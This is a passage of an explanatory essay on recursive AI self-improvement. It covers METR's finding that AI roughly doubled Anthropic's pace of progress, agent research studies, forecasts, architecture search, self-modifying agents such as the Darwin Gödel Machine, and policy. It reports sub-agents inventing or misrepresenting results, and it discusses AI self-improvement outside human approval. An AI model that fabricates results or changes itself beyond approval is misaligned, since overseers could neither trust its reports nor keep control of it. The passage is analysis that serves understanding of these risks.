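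An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose, hypothetically, that the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again. The average would still be 9 percent per point, but each of the last four would have added more than 17 percent, which is above the threshold. The economists think the effect of each point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

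They also describe how an acceleration could begin and then stop. AI might improve only one part of the training process. If two necessary steps each use half of the computing power, cutting one step's use to zero only doubles the overall efficiency. Some improvements also have a limit, since code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. In a test by METR, AI agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars.

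The acceleration might also be limited to work where results are easy to check. AI could become extremely good at improving algorithms, mathematics and software while getting better at other work much more slowly. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly separates faster improvement of models from faster change in society, which depends on adoption and other obstacles. Someone could reasonably expect an explosion in one of these and doubt it in the other.

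Forecasters surveyed by METR in August 2025, before the models of 2026 came out, also thought a sharp acceleration was unlikely but possible. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective computing power, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Among superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, the median was 8 percent.

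### Naam's case

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, is usually optimistic about new technology. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps improve itself and expects extremely rapid progress. But he argues that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger "to sustain itself, let alone run away", even if AI did the research with full autonomy.

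He uses Cunningham and colleagues' model but reaches a more pessimistic result than their comparison of 9 percent with 15 percent. Another calculation based on their paper shows how large the gap could be. Older research suggests that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. If a company spends a tenth of its research budget on running AI researchers, and divides its money sensibly, those researchers contribute about a tenth of its research effort. One point then raises total effort by only 1.5 to 3 percent, a tenth to a fifth of the 15 percent threshold.

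Survey results can lead to a similar conclusion. Technical workers told METR that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable or productive, far less than Anthropic's fourfold figure. Over 16 ECI points, the lower figure would make the loop about seven times too weak, and the higher figure about three and a half times too weak. Much of the difference between Naam and the economists could therefore come from which productivity estimate one believes.

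Naam also argues that progress has required exponentially more money, staff and computing power to maintain its pace. Better AI may therefore be needed just to prevent a slowdown, which would explain how AI could write most of a company's code without visibly speeding up progress. He adds that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process. In a later article, he argues that large groups of agents achieve less than many people believe, which would mean a low λ.

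The best reason to doubt his conclusion is that the loop's strength is changing quickly, which makes a fivefold gap less of an obstacle than it would be in a mature industry. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the company knows how small that share was at the start. But if running AI researchers came to account for half of research spending, the same calculation would give a gain of 7.5 to 15 percent per point, the top of which is right at the threshold.

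Newer evidence also counts against Naam's claim that progress has not accelerated. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving nearly twice as fast since October 2025, mostly because of AI, according to Williams. Faster progress still doesn't prove that the loop can sustain itself, because the companies' other inputs were also growing. Naam says that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

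### Measurements that would decide the matter

The most useful measurement would be how much research output rises from one model to the next. A company could randomly assign its newest model to some teams and the previous one to others, then compare their discoveries, not just their lines of code, over several months. If each ECI point consistently added 20 or 30 percent to research output, Naam's case would be very hard to defend. If it added 2 percent, a takeoff would require some large change in how companies use AI.

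To measure the compute bottleneck, a company could randomly vary how many researchers and how much computing power its teams receive. Cunningham and colleagues admit that this would be expensive, so they suggest asking managers instead how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing, millions of automated researchers would not help much either. Companies could also publish how often the results of small experiments hold up in their largest training runs.

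For the growth model, researchers need estimates of λ/β from settings where computing power stayed roughly constant, so that they don't credit software with gains from hardware. At a value of 0.6, a burst of progress would fade, while at 1.5 it would build on itself until something else stopped it. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training stage and the later stage in which models learn from automatically checked answers. To test research taste, companies could have models judge ideas in unfamiliar areas, as one of Field and colleagues' interviewees suggested, and compare the results with experienced researchers' judgments of the same ideas.

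## What experiments and measurements show about the difficulty

In an outside study published in 2026, AI agents did all the engineering needed to study two open research questions, but experts firmly rejected the papers the agents wrote. In another outside study that year, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. These results give less reason to doubt that AI can speed up AI research, but they don't show whether the speed-up will keep growing.

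### Two unpublished research questions

Most tests of AI research ability give an agent a score to improve, and agents have become very good at this. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. But researchers also have to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question and recognize when to start over, and tests with a fixed score don't measure these skills.

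Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to blind peer review. One of three papers by Sakana's system scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. The company Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at ACL, a leading conference on language research, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. But acceptance is weak evidence of quality. NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, and the results suggest that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes.

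Kirgis and colleagues therefore took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and the original researchers graded the result as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control those personas. The other was about how to detect when a model that predicts from tables of data receives data unlike the examples it was given.

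Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and could use a computer, search the web and delegate work to other agents. It had six days, $3,000 to pay for the model and separate credit for experiments on GPUs. The paper on personas got a 2 and the paper on tables got a 1, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. The graders thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents' problems began when the first experiments gave disappointing results. The agent studying personas had set aside about 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other agent considered six approaches and, after weak tests, dropped them all within 14 hours. It then argued that no such detector could exist.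 Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the flaws that the human graders later raised. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting over, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

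This matters to the argument about research taste because a system that can tell good papers from bad ones could use that judgment to train a better researcher. But both papers were bad, so the result doesn't show whether the AI reviewers recognized poor work or would have rejected any paper.

Two cases can't establish how often agents fail. An agent that succeeded on half of such questions would still fail both of two chosen at random a quarter of the time. The reasons for failure are better evidence, because they recurred. When Kirgis's team repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, the agent again ran weak experiments and made no new contribution. It found a more realistic dataset, but spent its $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused.

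There are several reasons to be cautious about the result:

- The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way.
- They had spent months on their research and used far more computing power.
- The agents had to submit a paper and could not simply report that they had failed.
- Some leading members of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, as they acknowledge.

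The team released most of its records so others could check its interpretation. It could not test Claude Fable 5, a stronger model whose ability to do AI research Anthropic had deliberately limited, and newer models have come out since. The study is therefore good evidence that leading models available in mid-2026 struggled to take charge of an open-ended project, but much weaker evidence about how much they could speed up a person who supplies the judgment.

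### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI R&D, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude still works under human supervision when it leads. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind this figure, which would be too high if the models exaggerated AI's role. But if Anthropic used the same rating method throughout, a constant bias is unlikely to explain such a steep rise.

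The figure is the share of the work that Claude leads, which may differ from its share of the progress. If people hand over the best-defined projects first, the remaining 74 percent will be harder to automate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the blogger Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The forecast assumes the harder work won't slow the trend much.

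OpenAI said on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities. According to the news site Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Because that figure excludes failed tasks, agents must have completed fewer than half of all attempted tasks of that length on their own.

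Both companies' figures fit what Kirgis and colleagues observed. An agent may do several days of well-defined work and still be unable to recover when the original plan turns out to be wrong.

Measuring how much AI speeds people up is harder. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (METR, 2025) describes a trial in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) explained the following February that people who relied heavily on AI often stayed out of this trial or held back some of their tasks. The trial therefore probably underestimated the speedup.

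In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company's staff survey for its sample size and wording, and said the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

In July, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried instead to estimate the gain from the volume of code (Kwa, 2026). Starting from the eightfold rise in the amount of code that Anthropic merges per day, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. The gain in output is well below eightfold because research also depends on other work. For example, if coding and other work contribute equally, and output is proportional to the square root of each, eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, which may be too generous, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his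 conclusion.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data to find out whether the company's progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. METR saw test scores for unreleased models and records of training and computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. It published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

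METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Cunningham and colleagues used. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3.

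METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI but considered that number very uncertain. AI mostly helped human researchers and rarely made important contributions alone.

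Employees reported much larger gains. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered them quickly and because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

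The estimates are easier to compare when each one is next to what it measures.

| Estimate | What it measures | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | Employees' own productivity | About 12 times |
| Kwa, July 2026 | A researcher's total output, based on the volume of code | More than 2 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | Growth in benchmark scores | 1.7 times |
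| METR, November 2026 | Growth in benchmark scores, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 times |
| METR's overall judgment | Improvement on well-specified tasks | About 2 times |

Zvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had not accelerated, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. But having more models to compare can make progress look faster, because the best available score is updated more often. Epoch AI adjusts for this when it tests whether AI capabilities have accelerated.

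METR lists other possible errors. The benchmark index favors tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on the less clearly defined work that Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 might also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. On the other hand, some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index had sometimes understated improvements in real use.

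Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although AI companies have given it free access to their models. Investors might welcome evidence of rapid progress, but the finding was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive had just called for AI development to slow down.

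The redactions are a more serious problem. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on hidden evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the evidence was commercially sensitive and could help other companies move faster. This is a plausible reason for secrecy, but outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure without the evidence. Even the people who saw it were unsure how to interpret it, and METR's team had some disagreements.

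### Whether METR contradicted Anthropic

In September, before METR finished its work, Anthropic said it had found no sustained twofold speed-up attributable to AI. METR's estimate of "about twice as fast" includes every cause of faster progress, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement.

Suppose the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase. AI alone then raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one, slightly below Anthropic's threshold. With the benchmark estimate of a 1.9-fold overall increase, the figure is about 1.7. If the overall pace tripled, the top of METR's range, AI's contribution would be well over twofold.

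The word "sustained" matters too. METR estimated the pace as of October, and thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. If so, AI's average contribution over the year was smaller than its latest contribution. METR also had data from newer models. Zvi notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which METR's figures do not contradict.

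METR and Anthropic disagreed about how close Anthropic's models had come to the company's early-warning threshold, which Rodriguez describes as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic said in August that it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to KSL, METR also said that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration.

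McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a new analysis from Anthropic. The two sides' numbers are close enough that the disagreement may be mostly about how to count AI's contribution and how long it must last.

### Who changed their minds

Tom Davidson of Forethought was among the forecasters who changed their views after METR's report. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he wrote that full automation of AI R&D now seemed considerably closer because AI was already speeding up research more than he had expected. He also thought an intelligence explosion was moderately more likely, but described the evidence as far from overwhelming.

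Davidson divides the feedback loop into three steps: better AI provides more research labor, that labor increases total research effort, and that effort produces better AI. He became much more confident in the first step but only slightly more confident that extra labor would overcome a shortage of computing power.

Anthropic's pace of progress doubled without faster growth in training compute. This counts against the most extreme compute-bottleneck view, which says extra research labor barely helps unless computing power grows faster too. Davidson thinks a milder version is still plausible, in which limited computing power eventually caps progress at several times its present pace. Anthropic's experience doesn't rule this out, because a company can double its pace long before reaching such a limit.

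Some people doubt that AI caused the acceleration. If effort from AI did not increase much, then the same amount of effort must have produced more progress than before, unless hiring or the computing power for experiments also grew faster. More progress from the same effort would strengthen the third step.

Zvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a smaller effect, a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Zvi changed his own views little because he had already expected rapid acceleration. None of these people had dismissed self-improvement, so their reactions don't show that the report persuaded committed skeptics.

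### The record of past forecasts

Forecasts collected by the Forecasting Research Institute show that experts have often underestimated how fast AI would improve. In a 2022 tournament, AI specialists expected a system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad around 2030, and superforecasters expected it around 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025.

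The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms all but the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Those results are a good reason to distrust slow forecasts for benchmarks, but much weaker evidence that 2050 is wrong, because AI can pass difficult tests long before it can do every professional job.

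Enthusiasts have made mistakes in the other direction, predicting advances decades too early. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist in the twentieth century. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

Recent forecasts by company leaders have had smaller errors. In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within a year. In May 2026, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged. Amodei's forecast was too optimistic even for his own company, but it was far closer than a forecast of little change would have been. OpenAI did better with the research intern that Altman had promised for September 2026, but OpenAI itself defined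 the goal and decided when it had met it.

Some forecasts of fast progress may even have been too slow. Zvi says METR's estimate puts Anthropic several months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario of rapid automation that Field and colleagues asked their interviewees about. The comparison covers only one stage of the scenario, and being ahead at that stage doesn't make the later events more certain.

In a small survey by Kirgis and colleagues, the project's collaborators were somewhat too hopeful about an agent's research and too pessimistic about its engineering. Before seeing any results, twelve of them gave a median probability of 30 percent that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and neither paper came close. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, which didn't happen.

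### Which doubts still stand

The claim that AI is too unreliable to do the practical work of AI research has weakened most. Agents ran complicated experiments for days. Some of the agents they delegated to gave unreliable reports, but those reports did not reach the final papers. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases of invented or misrepresented results, and the supervising agent caught all of them.

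The claim that AI tools make programmers busier without making research faster has also become harder to defend, because METR's evidence for faster progress includes benchmark scores as well as lines of code. But attributing the faster progress to AI depends on an outside team's judgment of mostly secret evidence at one company, so a skeptic can reasonably accept that progress has sped up and still question the 80 percent figure.

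Doubts about AI's judgment have held up better. No controlled test has yet shown an agent repeatedly taking an open research question, abandoning a bad approach and producing work that specialists consider important. Companies may still make rapid progress by letting people choose the direction and giving the rest to AI, but they could not replace the researchers entirely that way.

The compute bottleneck also remains a serious possibility. METR saw no evidence of an obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding changed several times during the assessment and it wasn't confident in this conclusion. The largest productivity claims also give the doubters some support. If Anthropic's researchers had become 12 times as productive while progress only doubled, most of the extra labor was being lost to a shortage of experiments or to harder problems. If their gain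 was closer to twofold, much less was being lost, and further gains in AI labor could speed up progress a lot.

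## How these views have shaped what the field works on

For about forty years after Eurisko, few researchers tried to build a complete self-improving AI, though many worked on automating parts of AI design. Attempts at complete systems multiplied once language models could write usable code. This timing suggests that a lack of tools held the field back more than a belief that self-improvement was impossible did. That belief probably did more to discourage research on the consequences of self-improvement, since such research needed no special technology.

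### Automated machine learning and architecture search

Automated machine learning uses software to do some of the work of building a machine-learning model, such as cleaning the data or choosing the settings for training. One of its best-known branches is neural architecture search, in which a program designs the structure of a neural network. In *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), White, Safari and colleagues trace the idea to the late 1980s and count more than 1,000 papers on it in about two years.

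People begin by defining a search space, the set of designs from which the program may choose. A search strategy then picks designs to try, and a performance estimate predicts how good each would be, ideally without training it in full. The goal is to find the design a with the lowest value of

L_val(w*(a), a),

where w*(a) stands for the connection strengths that the network has after training, and L_val measures its errors on examples kept out of the training data.

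Automating the design of neural networks became popular after Barret Zoph and Quoc Le wrote *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They used one neural network, the controller, to propose designs for others. They trained the proposed networks, up to 800 at a time, and rewarded the controller according to how well each network performed. For a language task, the controller designed a small unit that the network applies at every word. There were about 6 × 10^16 possible designs, of which the controller could try 15,000, or one in four trillion. The best of them predicted text better than the earlier models in the comparison. In image recognition, one of the controller's designs had an error rate of 4.47 percent, close to the 3.74 percent of the best human design.

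People still made many of the decisions. Zoph and Le fixed every other setting while the controller designed the language unit, then tuned several of those settings separately. Later researchers often fixed the overall layout of the network too and searched only for a small block to repeat within it. White and colleagues explain that a narrow search space makes good designs easier to find but reduces the chance of finding a truly new one.

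Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, measured how much the search itself contributed. For each combination of eight search methods and five image datasets, they trained eight designs found by the method and eight drawn at random from the same search space, using the same training procedure. The random designs did better on average in 13 of the 40 comparisons. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the largest gain from searching was 0.69 percentage points, while changes to the training procedure made a difference of more than 3 points. They also trained 214 random designs from one popular search space, and all scored between 96.2 and 97.6 percent. The experts who defined that space had already excluded most of the bad designs, so searching it could improve little on choosing at random.

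Few people had noticed this, partly because they had rarely checked. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar complained that published work lacked adequate comparisons with random search. But Yang and colleagues tested only methods that need less than four days on one graphics processor, so a search that uses more computation and covers a wider space might do better. White and colleagues write that architecture search has beaten the best human designs on many tasks.

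Even a very successful search would not have led to an intelligence explosion, because better networks did not improve the search. A program that classifies images with 98 percent accuracy can't design networks any better than one with 97 percent accuracy. Each search therefore produced one improvement, and the next search used the same program. Researchers were willing to automate the design of AI, but their systems lacked the feedback that Good's argument depends on.

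### Clune's proposal

Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, wanted to automate far more. In *AI-GAs* (2019), he proposed an AI-generating algorithm, a fairly simple program that would learn for itself how to produce general AI. He contrasted it with what he called the "manual AI approach", in which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and hope somebody will eventually combine them.

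Clune based his main argument on the history of machine learning. In computer vision, researchers first wrote the rules for recognizing objects by hand. Next they designed only the features, such as edge detectors, and let a program learn how to use them. From about 2012, they let neural networks learn the whole task, and performance improved. Clune expected learned methods to replace hand-designed ones in building AI too. He also pointed out that evolution, a very simple process, had already produced human intelligence, although it took an enormous amount of computation.

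An AI-generating algorithm would need to learn the structure of neural networks, the rules by which they learn, and the environments in which they train. Clune considered the environments the hardest and least studied part. He and his colleagues had begun working on them with POET, a program that trains simulated robots on obstacle courses. When a robot does well enough on one course, POET copies the course and changes it slightly. It keeps the new course only if it is neither too hard nor too easy for the existing robots, then assigns a copy of the robot that does best there to train on it. Robots sometimes got stuck on one course until POET replaced them with a robot trained on another. But POET could vary only features such as the width of gaps and the height of tree stumps, so it could not have taught a robot to open a door or do mathematics.

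Clune attributed the dominance of the manual approach partly to how science rewards researchers. Universities and companies encourage small teams that publish a few papers a year, and a paper about one building block suits such a team. Combining dozens or hundreds of blocks could require a large group to work for years on something like the Apollo program while publishing few papers.

This explains why so many researchers worked on separate pieces, but not why so few took up Clune's alternative, which he thought small teams could begin immediately. The technical obstacles he described explain that better. A program that learns how to learn has to train on many tasks, often repeating the whole learning process for each, which took too much computation for anything but simple problems. Nobody knew how to score an environment generator either. A test of general intelligence would give no useful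 signal until the system was already fairly intelligent, just as an IQ test can't guide the evolution of bacteria. Clune attributes the field's habits to incentives and practical difficulty, and doesn't claim that his colleagues thought the idea was impossible.

He thought his approach was slightly more likely than the manual one to produce general AI first, but he was very uncertain. By 2021, some other researchers also thought his approach might be the best path, according to UBC Computer Science (2021).

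### Three systems from 2024 and 2025

Large language models made parts of this research program practical because they could suggest sensible changes to code. Earlier systems had mostly made random changes or chosen from a list. The three best-known systems that use this ability each improve something different.

In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana introduced The AI Scientist, which Clune helped develop. The system automates writing a machine-learning paper. It proposes an idea, writes and runs the code, describes the results and reviews its own paper. The first version started from human-written code for a particular research area, and a later version produced the workshop papers that went through peer review. Its discoveries could help someone build better AI, but the system doesn't use them to change itself.

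*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), another project involving Clune, describes a system that does change itself. It consists of coding agents, programs that let a language model read files, run commands and edit code, including the agent's own. The system picks an agent, has it modify itself, and tests the result on programming problems. It adds working agents to an archive, including some that are worse than their parents, because their descendants may turn out better. On one set of real software problems, the share solved rose from 20 to 50 percent. The project takes its name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but accepts changes based on tests, without a proof.

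People kept several important parts of the system unchanged. The underlying language model stayed the same, so the gains came from better tools and instructions around it. The agents also could not change how the system maintained its archive or chose which agents would have descendants. Later projects have relaxed some of these limits. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, because an agent that programs well may be bad at improving itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to make modifications.

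Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves algorithms. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that it gives some of the best programs found so far to a language model, which writes new variations for an automatic evaluator to score. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists uses including scheduling work in data centers, designing circuits and speeding up matrix multiplication. Google reported that one of its discoveries made a calculation used in training the Gemini models 23 percent faster, which cut their total training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, so this is a case of AI helping to build its successor, but a 1 percent saving is far too small to start a rapid acceleration.

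A programmer using AlphaEvolve still has to supply instructions, a first version of the code and an evaluator, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). AlphaEvolve therefore works best where someone can write a reliable test of success.

| System | What it improves | What people fix |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | Machine-learning methods, described in papers | The language model and the system's own code |
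| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code of its own agents | The language model, the tests and the selection of parents |
| AlphaEvolve | Algorithms for problems that people choose | The problem, the starting code and the evaluator |

None of the three decides what counts as progress. This leaves open the question of research taste, although AlphaEvolve did surprise people about which jobs were safe. Designing new algorithms had seemed one of the safer ones until AlphaEvolve began doing it, according to an *Economist* article republished as Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*

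### The workshop and the companies

In 2026 recursive self-improvement got its own workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in Rio de Janeiro in April. Field and colleagues place the workshop at ICML, but it is listed on ICLR's official site. None of the 43 workshops named by Neu and Paquette in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* is about recursive self-improvement. The closest is a workshop on AI for mathematics subtitled "Toward Self-Evolving Scientific Agents". ICML had 247 proposals for 44 places, so the lack of a workshop on the subject doesn't show a lack of interest there.

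The organizers of the ICLR workshop included Schmidhuber and employees of ByteDance, Tencent and Meta, and the speakers included Clune and Matej Balog of Google DeepMind. The organizers described recursive self-improvement as "becoming a concrete systems problem" and asked for methods with measurable gains. They banned papers written by AI but allowed AI-generated material in experiments if authors disclosed it.

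The workshop accepted 110 papers, but fewer people work on AI that builds its successor than this number suggests. The organizers' definition of self-improvement also covered systems that rewrite their prompts and robots that adjust their controllers. Of the 106 papers not chosen for talks, only two have the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in their titles, according to ICLR's *Accepted Papers*. Many of the others are about a narrow skill, such as repairing code, reading charts or planning a robot's movements. "Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution" makes a claim in its title much like Yang and colleagues' finding about architecture search.

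Still, academics now had a respectable place to publish on a subject that some had avoided for fear of ridicule. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys everything from models that revise their own answers to systems that conduct AI research. Some of this work would have appeared under another name ten years earlier, so the research has changed less than the term's popularity suggests.

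Companies have gone further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called automating scientific discovery one of the company's main priorities, and OpenAI has since announced its automated research intern. According to the Los Angeles Times, xAI and Microsoft have also presented plans to automate more of AI development. Business Standard describes an Anthropic project in which AI agents worked on a problem that people had chosen, which was whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers made modest progress in about a week, while the agents came close to solving the problem in more than 800 hours of combined work. The comparison favors the agents, because two people working normal weeks would have spent only about 80 hours on it.

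Startups have formed to work on particular parts of the loop in which AI improves AI. Sakana and Intology automate the writing of research papers, and Ricursive Intelligence, founded by two former Google researchers, uses AI to design chips that later AI will run on. Chollet doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion, but he still works on self-improving AI at his company, Ndea.

### Safety work and policy

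People who worry about an intelligence explosion often argue that researchers' dismissal of the idea delayed preparation for it. Some evidence supports this. In 2009, AAAI panelists wanted to reassure the public, and many respondents in Field's survey thought AGI was too distant to worry about. In 2026, Chan and colleagues still lacked good data on several possible obstacles to an explosion.

Some of the missing work could have been done much earlier. Economists could have estimated the returns to AI research back in 2010, and companies could have begun recording how much their own tools sped them up. Neither task required advanced AI, so lack of interest in the scenario is a more plausible explanation for the neglect than a shortage of computing power.

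But an earlier start might have helped less than it seems in hindsight. MIRI took self-improvement seriously, but its work on the Löbian obstacle applies to systems that rely on proof, while today's companies rely on tests. Researchers who began preparing in 2010 would have had to guess what the technology would look like, and many would have guessed wrong. Nobody has estimated how much an earlier start would have improved safety.

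Other critics think the field has given too much attention to remote scenarios and too little to harms that AI already causes. After an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors objected that the letter focused on hypothetical risks. They wanted regulators to deal with the exploitation of workers, the use of people's data and the concentration of power in a few companies.

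Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one version of this complaint in three experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them more. This is good evidence against the idea that talk of catastrophe makes the public forget about bias or misinformation, but much weaker evidence about researchers and funders, who have limited time and money. The money for a grant on intelligence explosions might otherwise have gone to a study of discrimination, or the donor might never have funded such a study. Records of what funders cut when they began supporting work on extreme risks would help show whether that work displaced other research.

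Both complaints could be right. The field may have prepared too little for self-improving AI in the 2010s, and some of the money it spent on remote risks might have done more good elsewhere.

Self-improvement has received official attention in policy despite the doubts. A 2024 statement from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing says that "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". Field and colleagues cite it as an example of a red line, a limit that should trigger a strong response if crossed. Their interviewees were split on whether regulators should set such lines, but almost all favored requiring companies to disclose more. One difficulty with the Beijing rule is that it doesn't specify whether a person must approve each change or only the experiment as a whole. With the Darwin Gödel Machine, a person approves the experiment by starting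 it, but nobody approves each of the changes that follow.

Disclosure may matter more if companies keep their best research systems to themselves, as many interviewees expected. Participants mentioned the wish to keep an advantage over competitors in 12 transcripts, and in ten they mentioned that computing power used to serve customers is unavailable for research. A former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries. If so, selling access to the model could mean giving up far more valuable work. Participants also saw reasons for companies to release their models, above all the need for revenue, which came up in ten transcripts. Outside safety researchers can't study a system they have no access to, so companies' decisions about release could affect their work more than any opinion about an intelligence explosion.

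### What explains the neglect

Researchers might have neglected complete self-improving systems because they thought such systems were impossible, lacked capable models or computing power, or expected no publishable results. Some may have avoided the work because they thought it would succeed and be dangerous.

Disbelief was not the main obstacle to self-improving AI. The best evidence is that Lenat, Schmidhuber and Clune all believed in such systems and wanted to build them, but for decades none of the results went far beyond a narrow task or a design on paper. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* says a workable Gödel machine "remained elusive until the advent of powerful LLM agents", meaning agents built on large language models. Researchers evidently also needed a program that could make useful changes to code.

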